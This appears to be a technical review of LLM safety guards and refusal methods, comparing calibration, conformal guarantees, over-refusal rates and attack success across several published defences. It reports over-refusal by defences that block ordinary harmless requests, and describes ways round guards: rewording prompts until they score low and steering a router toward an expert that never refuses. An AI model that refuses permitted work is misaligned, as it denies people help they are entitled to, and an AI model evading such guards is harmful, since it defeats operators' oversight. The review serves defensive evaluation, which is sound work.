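Chang and colleagues tested RISA on three small models, two of them released in 2024. Do-Not-Answer is another set of prompts that a model should decline. The table gives refusal rates without and with RISA, in per cent.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, XSTest | 81 → 93 | 81 → 96 | 78 → 93 |
| Harmful, HarmBench | 68 → 90 | 67 → 98 | 77 → 95 |
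| Harmful, Do-Not-Answer | 63 → 86 | 50 → 94 | 55 → 92 |
| Harmless, OR-Bench | 26 → 24 | 4 → 8 | 55 → 46 |
| Harmless, XSTest | 12 → 15 | 4 → 14 | 7 → 13 |

RISA refused many more harmful prompts in every case, but its effect on over-refusal was mixed. Only two of the six changes in refusals of harmless prompts were statistically significant: a decrease for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and an increase for Llama on XSTest.

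Not all of the extra refusals of harmful prompts made the models safer. On HarmBench, the share of answers rated unsafe by two guard models fell from 20% to 7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 29% to 2% for Llama. On Do-Not-Answer, the share was already 0% to 3% before RISA. The largest gains in the table therefore come mostly from replacing safe answers with refusals, and some of those answers may have been useful.

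RISA hardly changed general performance. It altered none of the answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. On 3,153 science and mathematics questions, it wrongly refused 47 with Qwen2.5-3B, five with Llama and two with Qwen3-4B, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Generation took up to 10% longer, not counting the time to score the prompts.

Unlike most work on refusal, the paper also reports calibration. The probes had an expected calibration error of 0.05 to 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.04 to 0.07 on the 800 test prompts. These figures exclude the rules, whose scores are fixed values rather than probabilities. Harmful prompts make up 62.5% of the test set, so the probes' scores would need Elkan's adjustment for live traffic. The conformal limits don't need it, because each concerns only harmful or only harmless prompts.

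The statistical guarantees require new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. On OR-Bench, RISA wrongly replaced 1% to 5% of the answers to harmless prompts, which is consistent with the 5% limit. On XSTest, it replaced 12 of Llama's 98 answers to harmless prompts. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 12 or more would be below 1%. XSTest's harmless prompts probably differ from those used for calibration.

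The rules also contributed to the excess. They matched five of XSTest's 100 harmless prompts, and the rules alone raised Llama's over-refusal there by five points, so practically every match was a mistake. The probe alone gave lower over-refusal on XSTest than full RISA for all three models. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts equalled full RISA's in eight of nine comparisons and was two points lower in the ninth, so an operator might do better to leave the rules out.

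Raising the refuse threshold was a poor way to reduce needless refusals. Chang and colleagues raised it from 0.70 to 0.95 and kept the allow threshold at 0.15. Refusals on Do-Not-Answer fell by 10 to 17 points, but over-refusal fell by at most three points. The drop in over-refusal was small partly because a score of 0.95 from a rule still meets the higher threshold.

They also tried probes at other layers. For Llama, probes at three depths ranked prompts equally well, with an AUROC of 0.991. But the final-layer probe, which was used in the main results, had an over-refusal rate of 14% on XSTest, compared with 9% for the other two. A developer who chooses a probe by its AUROC could easily miss this difference.

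One of the comparisons with other methods looks unreliable. Adding a refusal direction to the activations should make a model refuse more often, but in this test it made Qwen2.5-3B refuse 98% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and only 1% of the harmful HarmBench prompts. The code may have added the direction for harmless prompts and subtracted it for harmful ones. Researchers do this to show that a direction controls refusal, but it is not a defence.

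### Why needless refusals are harder to correct

RISA can correct a missed refusal by substituting a fixed text, which always works once RISA has decided to act. To correct a needless refusal, it needs the model to write a proper answer, and the model may refuse again. The chance of success is

chance of correcting a needless refusal = chance that RISA asks for a new response × chance that the new response is an answer

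For Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench, RISA triggered a new response for 84 of 107 needlessly refused prompts (79%). When Chang and colleagues used only this part of RISA, over-refusal fell from 55% to 45% of the 200 prompts, a drop of about 20, so only about a quarter of the new responses were no longer refusals. The rate was similar for Qwen2.5-3B.

On XSTest, RISA often failed at the earlier stage. It asked for a new response to only six of the 20 harmless prompts refused by Qwen2.5-3B and one of the seven refused by Qwen3-4B. The low allow threshold causes some of these failures, but it also protects against the serious mistake of reopening correct refusals. RISA reopened only ten of the 907 correct refusals of harmful prompts across the three models.

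Better scores would therefore solve only part of the problem. The operator could also change how the model writes the new response, for instance with Qi and colleagues' method of shifting the odds from refusal words to answer words. Chang and colleagues did not test such a combination.

### What other guarantees cover

Several methods apply similar statistics to other errors. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, limit the attacks missed by a guard that gives no score. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, limit an average loss when one model passes doubtful cases to another. Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose UniCR, a unified framework for calibration and refusal that addresses wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

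| Method | What it limits | Strength of the limit | What it maximises within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISA | Harmful prompts in the allow range and harmless prompts in the refuse range | On average over calibration samples | Nothing explicitly |
| Risk-certified prompts | Share of attacks missed | 90% confidence | Share of harmless inputs allowed |
| Conformal Arbitrage | Average loss on a chosen measure | On average over calibration samples | Use of the preferred model |
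| UniCR | Share of given answers that are wrong | Doubtful, because the published formula is wrong | Coverage |

### Certifying a guard's instructions

Many operators use a general-purpose model as a guard and instruct it to reply only "block" or "allow". Such a guard has no threshold to adjust, and many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. Jawad and colleagues instead vary the guard's instructions to find those that block the fewest harmless inputs while keeping the missed-attack rate below a limit.

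To test a set of instructions, they run the guard on m held-out attacks and count the misses, k. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the true miss rate. The bound is the rate R at which

P(at most k misses in m attacks, if the true rate is R) = β

where β is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, writes 20 candidate sets of instructions and tests them all. With 20 chances for a lucky result, CPS divides the overall 10% chance of error by 20, which gives a β of 0.5%.

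This makes the test demanding. The Deepset collection provides 149 attacks for certification. To certify a 10% limit on missed attacks, a candidate may miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. With BIPIA's 903 attacks, it may miss about 67, or 7.4%. CPS found no acceptable candidate in four of 12 experiments.

The other procedure, CRISP, uses test results to improve the candidates. It rewrites the best certified instructions to block fewer harmless inputs, and the most promising uncertified ones to miss fewer attacks. Repeated testing on the same attacks could produce instructions that work only on those attacks, so CRISP limits the information the search receives about them. It first calculates a bound from the training data and rejects the candidate if that bound is too high. Otherwise it compares the bound with one from the protected attacks. If the training bound is higher, the search is told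 only that the check succeeded. If not, the search receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget, and it ends when the budget runs out.

CRISP found acceptable instructions in all 12 experiments. These were its results with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard, in per cent:

| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA attacks missed | BIPIA harmless inputs blocked | Deepset attacks missed | Deepset harmless inputs blocked |
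|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| None (original instructions) | 38 | 7 | 35 | 3 |

BIPIA's attacks are instructions hidden in documents that a model reads, and Deepset's are direct attempts to override a model's instructions. Neither collection measures how often models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Jawad and colleagues repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random divisions of the data, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the guard. With a 20% limit on the miss rate, CRISP certified instructions in 49 of them, and all 49 stayed below the limit on new test data. The average miss rate was 9%, so an operator willing to accept 20% would probably have blocked more harmless inputs than necessary.

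The guarantee for harmless inputs is much weaker. It limits how far the chosen instructions can fall short of the best certified ones, but with 20 candidates, BIPIA's 897 harmless examples and a further 10% chance of error, the shortfall could be almost 12 percentage points. Jawad and colleagues could not measure calibration because the guard gives only labels.

### Limiting an average loss

Some mistakes are worse than others, and an operator may want to limit the average harm instead of the number of failures. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between zero and a maximum, B, that doesn't increase as the system becomes more cautious. It chooses the least cautious setting for which

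n / (n + 1) × average loss on n calibration cases + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The average loss on a new case from the same source is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for each harmful prompt allowed and 0 for each one refused, this gives the same rule as before. With 99 harmful prompts and α at 5%, the system may allow four of them, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

Overman and Bayati use this to decide when a preferred model, the Primary, should hand over to a more cautious one, the Guardian. The Primary scores a list of possible answers, and the system keeps those within λ of the highest score. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among those kept. A larger λ sends more cases to the Guardian. The loss is the difference between the Guardian's highest score for any answer on the full list and its highest score for any answer kept.

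They tested this on 3,552 pairs of replies in which the more helpful reply was also the less safe one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness as the Primary. The Guardian was a rule that picked the safer reply using human-written severity labels. Over 30 random splits, with 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, the average loss stayed within every limit they set. At the same level of harm, the system was also more helpful than switching at random between the Primary and the Guardian.

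The test confirms that the statistics work when the Guardian has the correct severity scores. A real guard could make mistakes, and the guarantee would then limit the loss calculated from the guard's scores, not the actual harm. The system also had to choose one of two finished replies, so the experiment measured neither over-refusal nor attack success. Overman and Bayati say free text would need specially designed loss functions.

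### How much a system has to refuse

Operators who want to limit wrong answers often care about the error rate among the questions that the system answers. UniCR is meant to control this rate. It uses a small calibrated classifier to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, based on evidence such as the model's token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and support from retrieved documents. The system answers if this probability is above a threshold.

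The conformal threshold that Oehri and colleagues give would not work. With their formula, about 95% of the wrong calibration answers would pass at a tolerance of 5%. They seem to have used the wrong end of the distribution. Even if corrected, the formula would limit the share of wrong answers that pass, but not the error rate among the answers given. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are wrong and 5% of those pass, four wrong answers are given. If ten of the 20 correct answers also pass, four of the 14 answers given are wrong, or 29%.

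Oehri and colleagues report error rates of 4.8% to 5.3% against a target of 5%. However, they don't name the models they tested, and eight of the nine authors have placeholder e-mail addresses. The results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

Simple arithmetic can test claims of this kind, because a system can't cut its error rate without declining a minimum share of questions. Let R be the average loss when the system answers everything, t the target among answered questions, B the maximum loss on one question, and s the share it declines. Declining removes at most s × B of the loss, so the system can meet the target only if

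R − s × B ≤ t × (1 − s)

and rearranging gives the abstention floor:

s ≥ (R − t) / (B − t)

With a base risk of 12%, a target of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, a model must decline at least 0.07 / 0.95, or 7.4%, of questions to reach the target. Any report that a method reaches it while declining only 3% of the same questions must contain an error.

The system reaches the floor only if every answer it withholds is wrong. If only 40% of them are wrong, B in the formula becomes 0.4, and the system has to decline 20% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it withholds 80 wrong answers and 120 correct ones. If it declines at random, 12% of the answers it withholds are wrong. The error rate among the rest stays at 12%, so the system can't reach the target however many questions it declines.

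### Attackers and changed traffic

In the example with 99 prompts, the proof assumes that a new harmful prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An attacker who rewrites a prompt until it scores low breaks this assumption. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the system can keep trying. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 45 tries will succeed about 90% of the time.

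Rewordings of the same request are not independent, so actual success rates can be higher or lower. Jawad and colleagues tested up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, again with GPT-4o-mini as the guard. With instructions from an optimiser that ignored the limit, 80% of the attacks had at least one variant that passed within 40 tries. With CRISP's instructions at a 10% limit, at most 7% did after 100 tries. Those instructions also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the main test, so much of this robustness may come from blocking more inputs of every kind. Jawad and colleagues say their certificate doesn't cover repeated or adaptive attacks, and Chang and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack on RISA.

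Traffic can also change when no attacker is targeting the defence. Suppose 70% of harmful prompts are of a familiar kind that passes 2% of the time, and 30% are of a newer kind that passes 12% of the time. The overall pass rate is 5%. If the shares reverse, it rises to 9%, although neither the scorer nor the threshold has changed. Replacing the underlying model can cause a similar failure, because the new model may give the same prompts different scores.

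One way to handle a changing mix of prompts is to set a separate threshold for each group of prompts. If at most 5% of the harmful prompts in each group pass, at most 5% pass overall, whatever the mix. Oehri and colleagues propose this for questions with strong and weak support from retrieved documents. Separate thresholds don't help when the prompts within a group change, so their claim that UniCR remains valid under changed traffic is too strong. Each group also needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 harmful prompts for a 5% limit and preferably many more.

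RISA checks for unfamiliar activations to handle new kinds of prompts, but it keeps the model's first response to those prompts, so an unfamiliar attack that has already worked on the model gets through. An operator could refuse unfamiliar prompts instead, but that would mean refusing more harmless ones. The check flagged 4% to 9% of XSTest's harmless prompts as unfamiliar, compared with at most 3% of the prompts in any harmful set.

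For repeated attacks, the operator could calibrate on whole attacks instead of single prompts. They would run an automated attack with, say, 100 tries on each of 99 harmful requests and record the lowest score it reached on each request. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these scores would limit the same attack's chance of success on a new request to 5%. This threshold would be lower than the original, so it would cause more needless refusals. A different attack could still do better, so the operator would need to keep collecting new attacks and recalibrating.

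## Combining several defences through a learned router

A threshold on a single score fails against any attack that leaves the score unchanged. Some developers therefore combine several detectors and train a model, called a router, to decide which to rely on for each input.

One hybrid defence from 2026 uses a learned router to combine three versions of Llama-3-8B, which its developers call experts. Most of its tests concern wrong answers rather than harmful ones. The questions come from HotpotQA, FEVER (whether claims are true), CSQA (common sense) and SIQA (social situations). The attacks misspell words or swap in synonyms to make the model answer wrongly, and the developers define attack success as the share of attacked questions it gets wrong. The refusals in these tests are knowledge refusals.

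### The three experts

The entropy expert refuses when the model is undecided about its next word:

H = −sum over possible tokens of (probability × log probability)

The rule comes from *LLM Lies* (2023), which applied it to the first token of each response from Vicuna-7B. The paper's attacks made the model state falsehoods, either by changing a few tokens of a normal prompt or by building a prompt from nonsense. With an entropy threshold of 1.6, the model answered every normal prompt and refused 61.5% of the lightly changed prompts and 46.1% of the nonsense ones. If the logarithm is natural, 1.6 is about the entropy of a choice among five equally likely tokens. The paper's percentages are all consistent with tests of just 26 prompts. In a test that small, a rule that refuses 10% of normal prompts would have about a 6% chance of refusing none.

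Another expert states whether it is sure of its answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) trains this behaviour by labelling each training question "sure" if the original model's answer matches the answer key and "unsure" if it doesn't. Its models refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions on three benchmarks, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The probability of "sure" may still differ from the chance that the answer is right, because the labels record whether the original model was right, while the same training also teaches correct answers. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, still only 60% of the labels are "sure". A variant, R-Tuning-U, labels the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure" whatever the model's accuracy, though *R-Tuning* reports that this variant improved ECE. The hybrid's paper claims better "decision calibration" for its own expert, but its results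 tables contain neither an ECE nor a Brier score.

The geometric expert never refuses. It uses a method that Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, developed to make models less sensitive to small changes in wording. The method finds the direction, v, along which the final-layer activations for an input's tokens are largest overall, and removes it:

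new activations = activations − (activations · v) × v

Suppose an input has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). An attack that changes both 3s to 5s then does not change the result. Wang and colleagues remove only one direction because accuracy on normal text fell sharply when they removed more.

The geometric expert answered 81.65% of ordinary FEVER questions correctly, compared with 51.76% for the undefended model. Fine-tuning probably explains much of this gain, because the method fine-tunes the whole model with the removal in place. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the method was about as accurate on normal text as their comparison models. Testing a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the same questions without the removal would show how much the geometry contributes.

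### What the router sees

The router bases its decision on 31 numbers:

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | Word count, character count, variety of words, punctuation, whitespace, capital letters |
| Entropy | 6 | Entropy, distance from the threshold, whether it exceeds the threshold, confidence derived from entropy, perplexity, shift in meaning between the original and altered input |
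| Sureness | 7 | Confidence in the answer, probability of "I am sure", the two combined, 1 minus confidence, sure or unsure, margin from the decision boundary, confidence gap |
| Dataset | 5 | FEVER, CSQA, SIQA, HotpotQA or other |
| Comparison of experts | 4 | Difference in confidence, agreement, lowest confidence, highest confidence |
| Geometry | 3 | Size of the part removed, share of the original length that remains, dominance of the removed direction |

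Some of these features repeat others, such as confidence and 1 minus confidence. More seriously, some would not be available in normal use. A deployed system has no information about which benchmark a question resembles and no access to the original version of a question that an attacker has altered. If the developers calculated the shift in meaning from the true original, it would be zero for every ordinary question and usually above zero for an attacked one. The router could then detect attacks from this value without analysing the text.

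### Choosing one expert or averaging all three

The developers built two versions of the hybrid. One averages the experts' predictions with learned weights:

combined probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃

The other, called ML Routing, picks a single expert for each input. Suppose that a claim is true and the experts give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is 0.625, so the system correctly classifies the claim as true. Picking the best expert gives a more confident 0.9, but picking either of the others gives the wrong answer. Picking one expert therefore improves on averaging only if the router can identify a reliable one. The system still has to run every expert, because the router uses their confidence scores to choose.

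A router that averages its experts or chooses one of them may not be calibrated, even if the experts are. Suppose half of all claims are true, and two calibrated experts using independent clues each give a claim an 80% chance of being true. Each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so the true odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%, but either kind of router gives 80%.

Letting the router choose between defences also creates a weakness. The geometric expert never refuses, so an attacker who can steer the router towards it may avoid refusal. The developers leave attacks on the whole system to future work.

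### Ordinary questions

The developers calculate accuracy only over the questions a system answers, which favours systems that refuse. The two right-hand columns show right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | System | Accuracy when answering | Refused | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Geometric expert | 81.65 | 0 | 81.7 | 18.3 |
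| FEVER | Averaging | 81.13 | 28.72 | 57.8 | 13.5 |
| FEVER | Router | 95.10 | 14.11 | 81.7 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | Geometric expert | 79.26 | 0 | 79.3 | 20.7 |
| HotpotQA | Averaging | 83.51 | 11.78 | 73.7 | 14.5 |
| HotpotQA | Router | 88.02 | 22.15 | 68.5 | 9.3 |
| CSQA | Geometric expert | 78.62 | 0 | 78.6 | 21.4 |
| CSQA | Averaging | 88.78 | 11.22 | 78.8 | 10.0 |
| CSQA | Router | 89.35 | 0.08 | 89.3 | 10.6 |
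| SIQA | Geometric expert | 79.99 | 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| SIQA | Averaging | 90.63 | 9.37 | 82.1 | 8.5 |
| SIQA | Router | 91.61 | 0.31 | 91.3 | 8.4 |

On FEVER, the router and the geometric expert answer the same number of questions correctly, but the router is better because it refuses about 14 of every 100 questions, and the geometric expert would, on balance, get those wrong. The developers' largest reported gain over the undefended model is 43.34 percentage points, also on FEVER, but it falls to about 30 points when refusals count as incorrect.

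On HotpotQA, the router gives about 11 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the geometric expert. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. By the formula for the abstention floor, the geometric expert could match the router's 88.02% by declining as few as 10% of questions, if it declined only those it would get wrong, while the router declined 22%. On CSQA and SIQA, the router hardly ever refuses and gives about 11 more right answers per 100 questions, which is a clear improvement.

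The other two experts can't be included in this comparison because the developers' table marks their refusal rates on ordinary questions "TBC". The figures for averaging on CSQA and SIQA are also doubtful. On both, accuracy and refusals add up to exactly 100.00%, which suggests that the refusal column mistakenly contains the error rate. If so, averaging may have correctly answered up to 88.8% of all CSQA questions and 90.6% of all SIQA questions.

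### Attacked questions

Under attack, the difference between the two ways of counting is much larger. These figures are also in per cent:

| Questions | Undefended model, right | Geometric expert, right | Router, refused | Router, accuracy when answering | Router, right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 89.4 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.0 | 76.3 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 8.0 |
| CSQA | 48.0 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 11.8 |
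| SIQA | 40.6 | 75.5 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 3.0 |

The developers count a refusal here as a successful defence, which makes sense if every altered question comes from an attacker. But the attacks make changes such as "plaaying" for "playing" or "film" for "movie", and many ordinary users write like that. The geometric expert would answer most of their questions correctly, while the router would refuse nearly all of them.

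The router refuses 0.31% of ordinary SIQA questions and 96.81% of attacked ones. The separation is surprisingly sharp, given that the four kinds of attack raised the model's entropy by only 0.12 to 0.55 on average. The feature that measures the shift in meaning could explain this gap. Retraining the router without that feature and the dataset labels would show how well it detects attacks from information a real system has.

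The reported attack success rates are also inconsistent. In seven of the hybrid's eight results on these questions, refusals and attack success add up to within about one point of 100%. That should happen only if every answer is wrong, yet most are right. By the developers' definition, the router's attack success rate on FEVER should be about 2%, not the reported 13.23%. The geometric expert never refuses, so its accuracy and attack success should add up to 100%, but on FEVER they add up to 109.45%. The undefended model's accuracy on HotpotQA even rises under attack, from 44.00% to 50.99%. The shares of right and wrong answers calculated from accuracy and refusals are therefore a better basis for comparison, though they depend on the same tables.

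### Unfamiliar subjects

The developers also tested the hybrid on two subjects outside its training data, aerospace engineering (80 questions) and climate science (2,364 questions). On unattacked questions, the router's accuracy was 92.50% in aerospace engineering and 91.37% in climate science, compared with 49.00% and 45.00% for the undefended model. The refusal rates are again marked "TBC", so some of this gain may come from refusing hard questions.

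Under attack, the router refused 62% of the aerospace questions and answered 85% of the rest correctly, so it got 32% of all of them right, compared with 45% for the undefended model. On climate science, the router got 18% right and the undefended model 27%. The router gave far fewer wrong answers, on 6% of aerospace questions and 3% of climate questions, so an operator may still prefer it where a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. The comparison omits the geometric expert, the strongest single defence in the earlier tests. The aerospace results are also imprecise, since 49.00% of 80 questions is 39.2 questions, which can't come from a single run.

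### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The remaining three test sets, SafeGuard, DAN and AdvBench, concern safety. SafeGuard contains harmless inputs and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the operator's. DAN contains jailbreak prompts. The developers compared the hybrid with two existing guards, ProtectAI v1 and NeMoGuard.

Their table doesn't list how many harmless SafeGuard inputs each system blocked, but the other figures allow an estimate. ProtectAI's accuracy, F1 score and refusal rate together imply that about 30% of the inputs are attacks. Each system's accuracy then gives its over-refusal rate, assuming that accuracy covers all inputs. The results, in per cent, are:

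| System | SafeGuard attacks blocked | SafeGuard harmless inputs blocked (estimate) | AdvBench refused | DAN refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 41 | 1 | 0.6 | 73.7 |
| NeMoGuard | 79 | 69 | 85.6 | 96.4 |
| Averaging | 92 | 56 | 97.5 | 77.7 |
| Router | 90 | 21 | 97.3 | 85.7 |

The developers list NeMoGuard as blocking 21% of SafeGuard attacks and missing 79%. They probably swapped the two numbers, because they also describe it as catching most attacks, and its accuracy and F1 score imply that it blocked about 80%. The table uses the corrected figure.

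The router blocks far more injections than ProtectAI, but it blocks about one harmless input in five. On AdvBench and DAN, a system that refused everything would score 100%. The sure-or-unsure expert was trained on factual questions, so it may give an "unsure" result for any prompt that looks different from those questions, harmful or not. Running it on harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones would test this, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* did with encoded prompts.

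The entropy threshold also changes with the dataset, from 4.60 for SafeGuard to 2.50 for AdvBench and 0.6709 for DAN. With natural logarithms, these are equivalent to choosing among about 99, 12 and 2 equally likely tokens. The developers describe the test as zero-shot, meaning the hybrid was not trained on such attacks. But an operator with mixed traffic cannot choose a different threshold for each kind of attack in advance. A request for a poem has many reasonable opening words, so a threshold low enough for DAN could make the hybrid refuse it.

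### Other uses of uncertainty

A fixed threshold may be a poor way to use entropy. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko et al. (2026) measure entropy at each layer of a model in a single run and look for a steady rise or fall. They found this trend a more stable sign of a jailbreak than the overall amount of entropy. Their method produces a continuous score, so an operator still has to choose a threshold, and even a good score can lead to many needless refusals. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.94 and its scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught 95% of jailbreaks would also flag about 29% of harmless prompts.

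### Routing inside one model

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *MoGU V2*, put the router inside the model it protects. They train two small add-ons, one that makes the model answer everything and one that makes it refuse everything. In each layer of the second half of the model, where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart, the router reads the activations and mixes the two:

output = w_answer × output of the answering version + w_refuse × output of the refusing version

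To save time, the router controls only the first five tokens, and the original model generates the rest. The full method adds about 141 million parameters to Llama-2-7B, an increase of about 2%.

Attack success fell from 38.3% to 2.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 61.8% to 6.6% on Falcon-7B. Refusals of 800 harmless instructions barely changed, going from 5.8% to 6.8% on Vicuna and from 4.5% to 3.0% on Falcon, while SafeDecoding refused 41% and 96% of the same instructions. But refusals rose from 6.1% to 10.5% on Qwen2-7B and from 3.4% to 13.6% on Phi-3.5-mini, so the method doesn't preserve usefulness equally well on every model. The harmless instructions came from a general benchmark, which is an easier test than prompts written to sound dangerous. The main results don't cover calibration, and training pushes the two weights towards 0 or 1 rather than towards a probability of harm.

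### One model with several heads

The hybrid's developers suggest replacing their three experts with a single mixture-of-experts model, in which different attention heads would specialise in entropy, confidence and geometry. They expect this to make the router unnecessary, but mixture-of-experts models normally have routers inside their layers.

Sharing parameters would save memory and computation, since the system would run one model instead of three. Training the parts together may also make them work better. When Du and colleagues trained some of the main model's attention parameters along with the router, attack success on Mistral-7B was 8.3%, compared with 23.7% when they trained the router alone. On Qwen2-7B the rates were 2.2% and 8.1%, and on Llama-2-7B they were almost the same. This comparison covers only attack success, and joint training may also have changed over-refusal.

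The main risk is that the detectors would fail together. If three detectors each miss 30% of attacks, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 30% do when they always miss the same attacks. Heads that read the same activations are likely to share more mistakes than separately trained models, because an attack that disturbs those activations affects every head.

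The heads could also interfere with one another. Removing the dominant direction from the final layer changes the word probabilities that the entropy head uses, so only the geometric head should have it removed. Training the model to say "unsure" more often could also make it refuse more harmless requests, because expressing uncertainty and refusing on safety grounds share internal directions. Before merging the three existing experts, the developers could measure how often they miss the same attacks. If the overlap is already high, sharing parameters would make their errors only slightly less independent.

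## Testing one defence on all three goals

The hybrid's developers set a different entropy threshold for each safety dataset, so their results describe several systems. In a joint test, evaluators first use separate data to choose the model version, system prompt, guards, thresholds and sampling settings, then keep them all fixed. Otherwise a developer could report attack success at a strict threshold and over-refusal at a lenient one, even though no single system has both results.

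### What a joint test needs

The evaluators run four kinds of prompts through the same configuration. The last column gives 95% confidence limits for some possible results, assuming the prompts are independent.

| Prompts | What to report | Example of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests under adaptive attack | Attack success rate for a stated number of tries | No success on 300 requests: true rate below about 1% |
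| Harmless prompts that look risky | Over-refusal rate | 50 refusals in 1,000: 3.8% to 6.5% |
| Ordinary traffic | Refusal rate and coverage | 50 refusals in 100,000: 0.037% to 0.066% |
| Questions with known answers | Accuracy, coverage and calibration of answer confidence | 800 right out of 1,000 answers given 80% confidence: 77.4% to 82.4% |

Ordinary traffic needs by far the largest sample because refusals are rare there. Five refusals in 10,000 prompts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%.

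The attackers should know how each defence is configured and get the same number of tries against each one. The evaluators count each harmful request once, however many rewordings the attackers try, because testing 100 versions of one request shows little about how a defence handles other requests.

Evaluators need to measure the harm score's calibration separately on ordinary traffic and on attacks. Suppose the score is calibrated on ordinary traffic, so 2% of the prompts that score 2% are harmful. If attackers reword harmful prompts until they also score 2%, all of those reworded prompts are harmful. An ECE over both groups would depend mostly on how many attacks the evaluators happened to include.

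When the system declines a question with a known answer, the evaluators should also record the answer it would have given. Otherwise, they can measure calibration only on the questions it answered, and they can't tell whether its refusals for lack of knowledge were sensible.

When two defences face the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose one refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts and another refuses 30. If they share 18 refusals, the first alone refuses 2 prompts and the second alone refuses 12, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If they share none, the split is 20 to 30, and one at least that uneven would arise by chance about 20% of the time. A close comparison therefore requires the results for each prompt as well as the two refusal rates.

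Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 each cover part of this design. None of them uses adaptive attacks or measures calibration.

### Eleven defences on six models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared 11 defences on six small open models from 2024. Some defences filter the prompt or check the response, some add instructions or examples to the prompt, and others reword it. The team used XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts, ordinary user prompts from the Open Assistant collection, and tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 of these labels by hand but don't report the rate of agreement.

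Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was the strongest defence against harmful prompts. The table gives rates without and with it, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful prompts accepted | Harmless XSTest prompts fully refused | Ordinary prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1 → 8.5 | 6.8 → 21.6 | 1.6 → 29.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1 → 0.0 | 6.4 → 53.2 | 2.8 → 14.6 |
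| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 → 1.5 | 4.8 → 17.2 | 1.6 → 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 80.8 | 2.0 → 67.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5 → 2.0 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 2.8 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 52.4 | 1.6 → 36.6 |

The same defence is tolerable on Llama but useless on Mistral, where it refuses two-thirds of ordinary prompts. On school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy stayed at 81%, while Mistral's fell from 55% to 1%. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, cut acceptance of harmful prompts from 18.1% to 7.5% on DeepSeek but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama. So developers can't assume that a defence's published results will hold on a different model.

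Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against their recommendation of a perplexity filter as the safest default for general-purpose assistants. The filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns a low probability, as it usually does to optimised attack strings. It fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary prompts on every model, more than twice its rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. It lowered acceptance of harmful prompts by 3.5 percentage points on Phi and by one point or less on the other five models. On Llama and Mistral, the reduction was half a point, or one prompt out of 200.

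The filter is recommended because it uses few resources and barely changed accuracy in tests. But benchmark questions are tidy sentences that probably pass the filter easily, while real users write fragments and make spelling mistakes. The filter could block their harmless requests, and a test without ordinary traffic can't detect this.

The response lengths reported for the filter are also puzzling. If over 40% of responses were short refusals, the average response should have become shorter, but it grew by 8% to 10% on the same set of prompts. The averages may leave out refused prompts, or the team may have measured length and refusals with different settings.

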